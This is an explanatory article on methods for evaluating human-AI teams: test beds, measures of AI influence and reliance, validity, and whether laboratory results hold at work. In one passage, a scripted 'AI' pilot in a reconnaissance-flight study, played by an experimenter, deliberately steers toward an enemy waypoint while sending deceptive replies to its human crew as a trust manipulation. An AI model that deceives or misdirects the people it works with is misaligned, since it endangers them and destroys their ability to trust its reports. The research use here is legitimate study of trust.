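# Evaluating human-AI teams: test beds, measures of AI influence, and validation in real settings

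## What is a human-AI team, and what kinds of claim are made about its decisions?

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that depend on each other's work and serve a common goal. A doctor who reads scans with a diagnostic program may be part of one, as may an air crew that shares its mission with an autonomous pilot. Researchers study these teams mostly in games, simulations and short online experiments. They are largely interested in shared decisions, which both a person and an AI system contribute to, whichever of them makes the final choice.

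A team differs from a person with equipment because its members depend on one another. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review written with the US military in mind, takes its definition from research on human teams: two or more members with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. This definition does not require every member to be human. An infantry soldier may depend heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but the dependence is not mutual, and the expert committee behind the review did not count the gun as a teammate. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, by Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, adds that the machine must have some independence of action and some initiative. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) takes a more practical test from earlier work, which is whether people can see what the machine is doing, predict its next step and direct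 it.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word "team" misleads users about what the machine can do. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make plain that the human is in control. The National Academies committee conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of good teammates. It kept the word, arguing that soldiers have long worked with animals and that membership of a team does not imply equal authority or responsibility. The choice of word matters little for measuring what a human and an AI achieve together, because the same tests are needed either way.

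### Two teams with little in common

Two experiments show how much the term "human-AI team" covers. In the first study in *Navigating AI Convergence in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teams* (Smith, Van Wagoner and colleagues, 2024), each participant played a security officer at the door of a secure building. The participant compared a photograph of the person seeking entry with the closest picture in the employee database. A face-recognition system reported a match or no match, either automatically or on request, and the participant then granted or denied entry. Each participant judged 24 pairs of faces.

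Bhatti, Demir and colleagues studied a very different team in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*. Two participants, a navigator and a photographer, worked with an "AI" pilot, who was actually a trained experimenter following a script in another room. Their task was to fly a simulated remotely piloted aircraft along a safe route and photograph targets. They communicated by text chat over five missions, in a session of about seven hours. In some missions the experimenters made equipment fail, and in one kind of failure the aircraft headed for an enemy waypoint while the pilot sent deceptive replies.

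The guard and the recognition system take turns, but the guard alone decides and could do the whole job without help. On the aircraft, nobody can complete the mission alone, everyone talks to everyone, and the team keeps making decisions about route, altitude, speed and when to take the picture. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, compared the guard study with another reconnaissance experiment, in which the AI was the navigator, and found little similarity beyond the presence of an AI. They also doubt that the AI in arrangements like the guard's is more than a tool. That doubt is reasonable, but excluding such cases would leave out the most familiar form of shared decision, in which a machine recommends and a person decides. The broad definition includes both cases. Its drawback is that a finding about one kind of team may not apply to another, and Hughes and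 Habli, who sorted the experiments in 53 papers into five main types of team, warn against treating the types as interchangeable.

Part of this variety comes from the field's mixed origins. The flight experiment belongs to the military and aviation branch of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers were already studying military teams in the field in the 1950s and 1960s. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a shift from studying how people use automation to studying how they team with autonomous systems. Human-computer interaction is a separate line of work that began with the design of interfaces and only later took up systems that adapt to their users, according to *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*.

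Psychological research on advice-taking is a third source. It examines how far people move from their own opinion when they hear someone else's, and an algorithm can replace the adviser with little change to the experiment. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) draws on this work to discuss cases where an AI offers a prediction or an explanation and a person makes the final decision. The traditions have no common vocabulary. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) reports no consistent definition of human-AI teaming across disciplines, and several names for what may be the same thing.

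### Three claims

People often make three claims together about decisions shared by humans and AI: that the team performs better, that the AI changed the decision, and that the same will happen at work. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

A claim about performance needs a correct answer against which to score each decision (a ground truth) and a baseline against which to compare the team. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" to mean that the team does better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Steyvers and Kumar call the latter, harder standard "complementarity".

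In an invented example, a guard and a face recognition system each check the same 100 faces. Working alone, the guard gets 70 right and the system gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 faces and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the system is right on 20 and the guard on 10. If the guard always keeps an answer that matches the system's, the team's score depends only on which answers the guard chooses for those 30 faces.

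| What the guard does when the system disagrees | Decisions changed | For the better | For the worse | Team score | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | No | No |
| Always follows the system | 30 | 20 | 10 | 80 | Yes | No |
| Follows it 60% of the time, at random | 18 | 12 | 6 | 76 | Yes | No |
| Follows it selectively | 18 | 16 | 2 | 84 | Yes | Yes |

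A guard who always follows the system gains ten points without exercising any judgement, and Steyvers and Kumar ask why a person should be involved at all in such cases. One reason is that law, ethics or safety rules may forbid full automation, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is a useful standard there. If the building must have a human guard, the system is worth using because it raises the score from 70 to 76, but if the guard is optional, a score of 76 is a reason to use the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that most people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams have synergy in mind, since otherwise they would use the better of the two alone.

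To establish synergy, an experimenter must score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on comparable cases. This cannot be done straightforwardly for the reconnaissance flight, because the navigator and photographer cannot fly without a pilot. The sensible comparison is probably with the same crew and a human pilot, but that tests whether the AI is a good replacement for the pilot rather than whether the team has synergy.

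The claim that the AI changed the decision is a claim about influence, meaning the difference between what people decide with the AI and what they would have decided without it. Testing this claim requires evidence of the decision without the AI, but not ground truth, since an AI can influence a decision even when nobody knows the right answer. An experimenter can ask for a decision, show the AI's advice, and let the person revise, which is called the judge-advisor design. The experimenter can also randomly assign some people to decide without the AI and compare the groups.

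The same amount of AI influence can lead to different performance. In the table, the guard who follows the system at random and the guard who follows it selectively both change 18 decisions. By this count the AI influences them equally, but the first guard's team scores 76 and the second's scores 84. Agreement is also different from influence. The guard who ignores the system still agrees with it on 70 faces out of 100, because both reached the same answer independently. In the face-checking study, Smith and colleagues measured agreement, which they call "AI convergence", by recording whether the participant's decision on each pair of faces matched the AI's. Comparing this rate between groups that worked under different conditions let them examine which conditions bring people's decisions closer to the AI's. The rate alone does not show how many decisions the system changed.

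A laboratory result alone cannot establish that the same will happen at work, however careful the experiment. The most direct evidence is a field trial, which is a controlled comparison during real work, with real users and real consequences. Without one, anyone who makes the claim needs to argue that the differences between the experiment and the workplace do not affect the result. In the guard's case, there are many such differences. At a real door, almost everyone is presumably a genuine employee, a queue forms behind each doubtful case, and the guard can lose the job over a mistake.

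### Trust and reliance

Many studies of human-AI teams measure trust rather than performance or influence. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the observable behaviour of acting on the AI's advice. The distinction owes much to *Trust in automation*, in which Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for a person to understand fully. Bhatti and colleagues similarly treat trust as a willingness to take a risk, which comes before the act of taking it.

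Trust and reliance have to be measured differently. Smith and colleagues measured trust by asking participants how strongly they agreed, on a scale from one to five, with statements about the competence of face-recognition systems. To measure reliance, they would have to look at what participants did once the advice appeared. The results can differ, because a guard may follow a system he distrusts when the queue is long or when a supervisor will question any override, while another may think highly of the system but rarely need it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), which deals with AI systems that explain their output, identifies a risk that researchers measure one and report it as the other.

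Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so high reliance is not good in itself either. A count of accepted advice cannot show whether reliance is appropriate, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also stresses. The two guards who each change 18 decisions have the same count, and an experimenter can tell them apart only by checking each accepted or rejected piece of advice against the correct answer. Several competing formulas turn these checks into a score.

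### Three ways for a result to mislead

Researchers sort the weaknesses of a study under three kinds of validity. Internal validity is the extent to which a study shows that the thing the experimenter changed caused the difference in results. In their first experiment, Smith and colleagues let some participants choose whether to see the AI's verdict, but the button for accepting help carried a statement that the participant was not very confident. Any difference between these participants and the rest might have come from that wording rather than from the freedom to choose. The researchers noticed the problem and ran the experiment again with a plain yes or no. Laboratories are well suited to random assignment and repairs of this kind, both of which are hard to do at a working security door.

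A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is named after. An agreement rate reported as influence fails this test, and so does a trust questionnaire reported as reliance. Other cases are harder to judge. Bhatti and colleagues proposed measuring trust in a teammate by counting the messages in which one member, without being asked, passes on information that another will need. They reasoned that people trust a teammate who anticipates their needs. That may be so, but a navigator might also send the pilot many unrequested reminders because he suspects the pilot will otherwise forget. Bhatti and colleagues therefore collected a trust questionnaire alongside the message counts. This is the usual way to check a new measure, though the check is only as good as the questionnaire.

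External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, tasks, systems and settings other than those in the study. A result can be sound in the other two respects and still lack external validity. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks, procedures and participants researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. The National Academies committee raised a similar concern about measures of how well an AI system explains itself. It doubted that a good score from a computer scientist questioning the system after the event, with time to spare, would carry over to a crew member who has to understand it at once, under threat and with incomplete information.

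## What are the laboratory test beds, and what can they show?

A test bed is a controlled task environment, such as a game, a simulator or an online experiment, for studying teams. Researchers decide what the participants see, what the AI does and what counts as success, and they can record every action. The reconnaissance flight and the judge-advisor experiment are both well established, but they produce quite different evidence.

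### A flight and a house price

Hughes and Habli describe the version of the flight task in which an AI is the navigator and people are the pilot and the photographer. Almost every step depends on a team member sending a message in time. The navigator begins a run by drawing up a flight plan and sending the pilot information about the first waypoint on the route. The pilot flies the simulated aircraft there, but someone must also give the pilot a target airspeed and altitude before the photographer can take the picture. Once the team has confirmed that the photograph is good, the aircraft moves on to the next target.

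The experimenter therefore gets both a mission score and a record of who told what to whom. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which one of the three roles was taken by a program built on ACT-R, a theory of human thinking written as software. Teams with the program scored as well as teams of novices, and both scored worse than teams with an expert in one of the roles. But the communication record showed that teams with the program volunteered less information, and members of good teams at this task tend to tell each other things before anyone asks. In another experiment with the same task, programs of this kind also reacted more slowly when conditions changed.

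The judge-advisor experiment is much simpler. In one from Hughes and Habli's sample, the participant reads a description of a house and estimates its price. The participant then sees the AI's prediction, adjusts it to reach a final figure, and moves on to the next house. Suppose the first estimate is $300,000, the AI predicts $360,000 and the participant settles on $345,000. The experimenter knows the participant's estimates before and after the advice, and can compare both, along with the AI's prediction, with the actual price.

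The flight task is better than the house-pricing task for studying coordination, because pricing a house involves hardly any. It is worse for studying influence, because a crew that has worked with an AI navigator from the start never states what route it would have chosen without it. The experimenter therefore has to compare that crew with a different one.

### What researchers have built

Most test beds involve very small teams. Hyesun Chung and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and identified 103 test beds (*Human Factors*, 2025). According to the University of Michigan's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams*, 58 of these (56.3%) pair one human with one agent, meaning an AI or robotic teammate. Only eight (7.8%) have several of each. Humans lead in most test beds, only two allow either a human or an agent to lead, and the way the members work together stays the same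 throughout. On a hospital ward, by contrast, staff change over during the day and responsibility for a patient moves between them.

Hughes and Habli coded 54 experiments and found a similar pattern. One human with one AI accounted for 34 of the 58 team line-ups they counted, and no experiment combined several humans with several AIs. Games were the most common application, with ten papers, ahead of classification with eight and aviation, military and space with seven. But only 17 experiments used commercial games such as *Overcooked*, in which players run a kitchen, while 29 used a task or simulation set up for research.

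Their five main types of team differ in how the members depend on each other and in whether they do the same job.

| Type of team | How the members work | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | The AI recommends and one person decides | Pricing houses | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members with different jobs work as a unit | Reconnaissance flight | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person and one AI with different jobs go back and forth, usually because neither can finish alone | Cooking in *Overcooked* | 6 |
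| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI do the same job together | Scoring goals in *Rocket League* | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more members do the same job together | Answering a quiz | 3 |

The remaining 12 experiments had rarer combinations of features. None of the 54 had a leader outside the team, although many workplace teams have one. The counts are only a rough guide to the field, because Hughes and Habli included only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. That rule leaves out papers on "human-autonomy teams", a common term in military research, and probably many advice experiments that don't describe the participant and the program as a team.

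*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025, gives a more hopeful picture of where the field is going. Researchers studied performance most often, followed by trust. The reviewers also report a shift since 2020 from controlled demonstrations towards applied settings with higher stakes. They inferred this shift from publication patterns and did not formally appraise the quality of each study.

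I would be careful with the word "applied" here, since it can describe an experiment's subject rather than where it happened.

All five disaster-response studies in Hughes and Habli's sample ran in a simulation or a game, and so did a study of a medical team diagnosing patients. The number of papers about hospitals and emergencies can therefore grow while most of the work still takes place in laboratories.

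How closely a test bed has to resemble the real job depends on what the researcher wants to know. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, compared existing test beds on three scales to choose one for research on military teams: how much the members depend on one another, how sophisticated the AI teammates can be, and how directly relevant the task is to the real setting. They reasoned that a researcher studying what makes people trust an AI teammate may need only moderate relevance to any particular job, as long as the other two are high. Someone evaluating a specific product for a specific use may need all three to be high. They found no agreed way to measure relevance, so researchers must largely judge for themselves whether a task is close enough.

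### Random assignment and a fixed AI

Laboratories are useful mainly because they allow fair comparisons. In an office or a hospital, the people who take up an AI tool may be more skilled, more curious or more overworked than those who don't. If their decisions are better, the tool may not be the reason. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign who uses the tool, so that any prior differences between the groups are due to chance.

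A laboratory lets researchers hold other conditions constant, including how often the AI is right, which an employer would struggle to do. Random assignment alone does not justify a laboratory, because field trials can use it too. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) held these conditions constant. They recruited 225 people online and randomly gave each of them one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, identifying birds in photographs, or classifying satellite images. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and others saw the AI's answer with short notes about the kinds of case on which it often failed.

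Everyone judged 30 items. In every task, the "AI" was a set of prepared answers, 22 of which (73%) were right. It made one mistake on the 20 ordinary items and seven on the ten difficult ones.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and notes | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | No |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes |
| Satellite images | About 90% | 73% | No significant change from people alone | No |

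Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average across many experiments, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. They use the review and bird tasks to explain when the opposite happens. Both tasks had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy, yet people lowered the AI's score on one and raised it on the other. They suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule it. People who score 55% on questions with two possible answers do barely better than chance, so they have little basis for correcting the AI.

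This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the two rows suggest. On satellite images, people were far better than the AI and still gained nothing significant from it. Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to the limited room for improvement, which may be right. The tasks also differ in more than human skill. A review is either genuine or fake, while each bird could be any of ten species. For birds, a note warned that the AI confused two particular species, which made the alternative answer fairly obvious, whereas the note for reviews gave only the AI's accuracy on reviews of that type.

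The team scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from the participants who saw the notes. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than unaided participants on either task. They did worse than unaided participants on two species of woodpecker, apparently because they accepted the AI's mistakes, which they would otherwise have avoided.

The review notes were also more useful than the participants seem to have realised. For reviews with more than three exclamation marks, a note gave the AI's accuracy as 20%. Since there were only two possible answers, anyone who reversed the AI's verdict on these reviews would have been right 80% of the time. Reversing it on very short reviews, where its accuracy was 40%, would have helped a little too. A participant who did both, and followed the AI on everything else, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%, achieving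 synergy without any talent for spotting fakes. So a lack of skill at the task can't fully explain why people failed to improve on the AI, because they also failed to use what they knew about it.

Watching people at work could not have produced these results, because tasks, software and error rates all vary together there. But the experiment covers only one invented pattern of errors. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, to imitate a system people would want to use. Its real accuracy was lower, because 30 items at that rate would have included too few errors. They argue that the false figure does not affect comparisons between groups who were all told it. This is fair for comparing the AI with and without notes, but the results are weaker evidence of how people would treat an AI whose real accuracy they knew.

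### Known answers and first answers

The hotel experiment used 800 reviews from travel websites, which the researchers treated as genuine, and 800 deceptive reviews written by online workers. Scoring was easy because the researchers knew which reviews were fake, something operators of travel websites usually do not know.

But the known answers come from manufactured cases. Someone who earns a living from fake reviews, and learns which ones get past the filters, may write differently from a worker who writes them for a single assignment. Using past cases with recorded outcomes avoids some of this problem and is common in medical experiments. It does not help with decisions that have no correct answer, such as how to word an apology or which of two sound plans to adopt. Test beds do include such decisions, but 52 of the 54 experiments that Hughes and Habli coded used problems with a definite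 answer, perhaps partly because they are easier to score.

Laboratory test beds can also record people's judgements before they see the advice. Workplace records normally show only the final decision, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether the advice influenced someone or the person already agreed with it. In the house-price experiment, the first estimate lets researchers make this distinction for every participant and every house.

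But asking for the estimate may change how the participant responds to the AI. Someone who has just typed $300,000 has thought about the house and may be reluctant to abandon the figure. At work, the AI's recommendation is often on the screen from the beginning, so the person may never form an independent view. In that case, the experiment would probably understate the AI's influence. Comparing separate groups, as Cabrera and colleagues did, avoids interfering with the decision, but it shows only the average difference between the groups, not which decisions the AI changed.

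### Letting the AI be wrong

How a team in a dangerous job responds to bad advice is perhaps the most important thing to know about it. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by giving people bad advice on purpose. Doing this in a hospital would be indefensible, and waiting for a real system to fail might take a long time and lead to deaths.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients from past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. A good rater would give high scores to the patients heading for an emergency and low scores to the rest.

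All participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they might also see the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its annotations pointing out relevant data, both, or neither. The researchers chose cases on which the AI did well, moderately and badly. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of the work, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

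The loss can exceed 100% because performance is measured by how well the ratings separate emergencies from other patients. At a loss of 100%, the ratings no longer separate them, and beyond that, people are more worried about the patients who are safe than about those in danger. Some of the misleading predictions concerned cases that participants handled easily on their own, so the AI worsened judgments that they could already make well. The annotations were supposed to let people check the prediction, but adding them made no significant difference.

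An average would hide this. As a rough illustration, if the AI were at its best for nine patients in ten and at its worst for the tenth, the midpoints of the ranges imply that the nurses would do about 43% better overall, while their judgement of every tenth patient would be slightly worse than useless. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails, and keeping the results separate.

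The experiment cannot show how often such failures happen, because the researchers chose the cases. To estimate that, a hospital would need to know how often the system it uses is wrong about its own patients. Working nurses may also not be so easily misled. The researchers call the participants nurses, but 450 of the 462 were students, and a nurse on a ward who doubts a reassuring prediction can examine the patient. The analysis did account for differences in clinical experience. Still, the safest conclusion is that a confident wrong prediction can overturn sound judgement, and that a hospital should find out whether this happens among its own staff.

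### Cheap enough to repeat

Laboratory experiments are often cheap enough to repeat. Cabrera and colleagues paid each participant $2 for about 15 minutes, so 225 participants cost $450 before any fees. They could also check part of their result against an earlier experiment, in which people working alone on the hotel reviews scored 51% with a bonus for accuracy. Their own participants scored 56% working alone without a bonus, which suggests that people tried about as hard without the extra money.

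An online test bed can run many more trials. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) reports 1,095 completed trials by teams of three, a number that few workplaces could match. However, only 276 people took part, and one of them completed 131 trials. The participants' average age was 20, and 233 of them were male. The results are therefore precise for a fairly narrow group of people, some of whom had become very experienced at the game. More trials with the same pool would increase that precision but would not show whether the results hold for other people.

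Laboratory studies can also be expensive, as the seven-hour flight sessions show. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are slower, more expensive and harder to plan than automated tests of an algorithm, and most of their projects have had only 20 to 30 participants.

Test beds let researchers repeat experiments, but the 103 in Chung's review served only 235 studies, or little more than two each. When researchers build a new environment for almost every question, they cannot easily tell whether a different result reflects the team or the game. This is one reason researchers have proposed shared, modular test beds.

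### An expert posing as an AI

Some AI teammates in laboratory experiments are really people, like the scripted pilot in the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" design. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) used it in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team* to study how people behave when they believe a teammate is a machine.

In the virtual reality task, three team members steered a spacecraft back to Earth through a series of rings. Each member controlled one aspect of its movement and saw only part of the view. Ten teams had three participants. In another 12 teams, two participants flew with "Alice", whom the experimenters introduced as an advanced AI that could understand and talk to them. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and had trained to perform it consistently.

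The teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings. The difference was not significant on easy courses, which had large rings, but the human teams did better on intermediate and hard courses. Participants who flew with Alice moved their controls more often, spoke less and had wider pupils, which is a sign of arousal. Over three sessions they came to trust Alice more and to rate her leadership and helpfulness more highly, but their teams' performance did not catch up with that of the human teams.

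Technical incompetence cannot explain this, because an expert was at the controls. An expert would normally be an advantage, as in the reconnaissance experiment that Lyons and colleagues describe. Qin and colleagues think that participants overcompensated for shortcomings they perceived in Alice, and that reduced communication also hurt the teams. Overcompensation fits the extra control movements. Reduced communication can be only part of the answer, since the human teams were also clearly ahead in the runs where nobody was allowed to speak.

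Believing that a teammate was an AI may not be what made these teams do worse, because they also differed from the human teams in other ways. The human teams had a beginner as their third member, while the others had a practised expert. A beginner who is learning at the same pace may be easier to fly with than an expert who has trained to behave consistently. Qin and colleagues also ran the human teams in one phase and the teams with Alice in another, with new participants, and do not describe assigning people to the two at random. A stricter test would put the same expert in every team and tell half the teams, chosen at random, that they were flying with a person. *When robots reshape teams* (2026) addresses part of the problem in a virtual search-and-rescue task, where the navigator was either a human or a robot and the two performed equally well.

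The experiment provides even less evidence about real AI systems. An actual program might fly better than Alice, or make strange mistakes that no human expert would make, and people might learn to allow for them. Qin and colleagues suggest that the AI's limited ability to adapt to its teammates probably contributed to the gap on hard courses, although the experiment used no AI. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (2021), which describes an experiment with a human-operated robot, more cautiously acknowledges that a real robot might have behaved differently. Wizard of Oz experiments are good for studying how people react to a supposed AI, especially one that nobody can build yet, but they are a poor way to predict how a team will perform with a particular product.

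### Simulated people

Researchers can also keep the AI and replace the people with a language model, which is instructed to play a particular sort of person. The result is not strictly a human-AI team, but it lets researchers try out many ways of organising one before recruiting anybody.

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) used 38 data-analysis problems from archaeology. An AI agent worked on each problem alone, with one simulated collaborator, or with two. One collaborator was told to focus on variables and calculations, and the other on the meaning of the question and the strength of the evidence. Thirteen arrangements, with three attempts at each problem, gave 1,482 sessions. Live studies of such long tasks are expensive and hard to control, and a real archaeologist could not approach the same problem as new 13 times.

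On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.71 alone. Adding either collaborator lowered the score slightly, to 0.69 or 0.68, and adding both lowered it to 0.63. The larger teams exchanged more messages and did more work, but useful ideas often didn't make it into the final answer. Kotalwar and colleagues then had the teams begin by writing down who knew what, who was responsible for what, and which evidence the answer would need. The teams also chose members who had to approve certain actions. These steps raised the three-member team's score by 0.13. The gains for the two-member teams were too small to be sure of.

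All the members ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, so differences in ability between models could not affect the comparison. But this also removed the main reason for bringing in another person, which is that they know things the agent does not. The simulated researcher had different instructions from the agent but no extra knowledge of archaeology. Under those conditions, an extra member adds coordination work and little else, so it is hardly surprising that the scores fell. Simulated people also have no career to protect or boss to please, and they do not get tired late in a shift.

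Kotalwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which such simulated collaborators reproduced important patterns in the behaviour of real participants. It is therefore reasonable to use them first, to find problems in a design and choose which versions to test with people. But researchers could discard a good arrangement too early, because one that fails among copies of a single model might succeed with people who know different things.

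## Why might a test-bed result fail to hold at work?

Suppose a face-recognition system improves guards' scores in an online experiment. A building's security manager may still doubt that it will help guards at the door, because the experiment differs from the job in seven ways.

| What differs | Typical experiment | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Online workers or students | Trained staff |
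| Stakes | A small payment | Injury, money, a career |
| Task | One task with a known answer | Several tasks at once, some with no agreed answer |
| Feedback | None | Some, often late or incomplete |
| AI system | Fixed or simulated | A product that its supplier keeps changing |
| Team structure | One person and one AI | Colleagues, supervisors and shifts |
| Duration | One short session | Months or years |

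The remaining premise is that any of these differences can change the result. If so, nobody can infer from the experiment alone what will happen at the door. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general.

The premises are mostly true, but a difference that can change a result may not change it. Anyone who rejected every experiment because of such differences would also have to reject a field trial from the hospital across town, where the staff, patients and software are different too. Rejecting a result because of a particular difference therefore requires evidence that the difference matters.

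### Size and direction

An effect measured in a test bed may change in size at work, or it may reverse direction. If a system raises the guards' scores by six points in the experiment, it might raise them by only two at the door, or lower them by three. A manager might still buy a system that helps less than expected, but not one that does harm. Almost any change of setting will alter the size of the effect somewhat, so a critic who predicts a reversal needs a stronger reason than one who predicts a smaller effect.

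Psychologists have checked how often laboratory results in their discipline hold in the field. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, found considerable agreement between the two on topics ranging from aggression to leadership. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, extended the check to 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, reports a correlation of about 0.7 between the sizes of the laboratory and field effects, where 1 would be perfect correspondence. The effect reversed direction in 30 of the 217 comparisons, or 14%.

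Lab and field results agreed much more closely in occupational psychology than elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.89 and only two reversals in 71 comparisons. The other 146 comparisons had 28 reversals, or 19%. Small effects reversed more often than large ones. Mitchell concluded, in APS's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?*, that "there's a nontrivial chance the lab will point us in the wrong direction".

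These figures are a reasonable starting point for research on human-AI teams, and the occupational ones are encouraging. But a high correlation does not mean the effects are equally large. If every effect were half as big in the field as in the laboratory, the correlation would still be 1. Mitchell's comparisons also predate nearly all current research on human-AI teams, where results can differ between settings for reasons specific to those teams.

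### What 106 experiments found

The central evidence on these teams comes from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual scores vary:

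g = (team average − baseline average) ÷ standard deviation × correction

The standard deviation measures the spread of scores between participants. The correction multiplies the result by slightly less than 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. For example, suppose 20 guards working alone get an average of 70 faces right out of 100, another 20 working with the system get 76, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is 0.6 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to a g of 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means the team did worse than the baseline.

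The baseline is the person alone for augmentation, and the better of the person and the AI for synergy.

| Comparison | Results | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 370 | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
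| Synergy where the person was better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the team did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The last two rows account for most of the overall synergy figure. Synergy was +0.46 where people were better alone and −0.54 where the AI was. The AI was better alone in about two thirds of the results, and averaging the two figures in those proportions gives −0.21, close to the reported −0.23. If researchers had chosen tasks so that people and AI were each better half the time, the same two figures would average −0.04.

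This rough calculation shows how much the result depends on what researchers choose to study. Vaccaro and colleagues warn of this possible "research topic selection bias". They also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, such as the reconnaissance flight.

The effects also vary widely around their averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects, excluding sampling error, at 1.19 for synergy and 0.40 for augmentation (standard deviations of about 1.1 and 0.6). If the effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of settings like those in the experiments would have positive synergy despite the negative average, and about 16% would have negative augmentation, meaning that people do worse with the AI than alone. The 42% estimate is fairly close to the raw results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, where the team beat both the person and the AI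 in 140 of 315 results (44%).

So the direction of an augmentation result will probably hold in a new setting of the same kind, while the direction of a synergy result has close to an even chance of holding unless one knows more about the setting. Workplaces differ from these experiments more than the experiments differ from one another, so the uncertainty at work is larger. The augmentation estimate of +0.64 may also be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals were more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for synergy.

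### Different people, higher stakes

Participants in these experiments are often online workers who are paid little and work fast. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants judged the sentiment of pieces of text with advice from an AI. They spent about five to eight seconds on each decision, and some never asked for a second opinion when one was available. This is a poor model of a doctor choosing a treatment, but the researchers point out that it is a good model of some real jobs, such as labelling data with an AI's help. Whether participants are unrepresentative therefore depends on which workers the result is meant to apply to.

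Professionals sometimes respond to advice differently from laypeople. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an experiment in which 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 laypeople did. The professionals heavily discounted any advice, which would reduce both the harm from a bad system and the benefit from a good one.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, however, synergy was −0.23 for experts and non-experts alike. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. This suggests that online experiments understate how much AI would help employees, although online workers may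 also have done different tasks.

Expertise could reverse the direction of synergy by changing whether the person or the AI is better alone. If novices are worse than the AI but the hospital's specialists are better than it, the likely result moves from the −0.54 row of the table towards the +0.46 row. A hospital can check which is better by scoring its specialists and the AI separately on the same cases before running a team trial.

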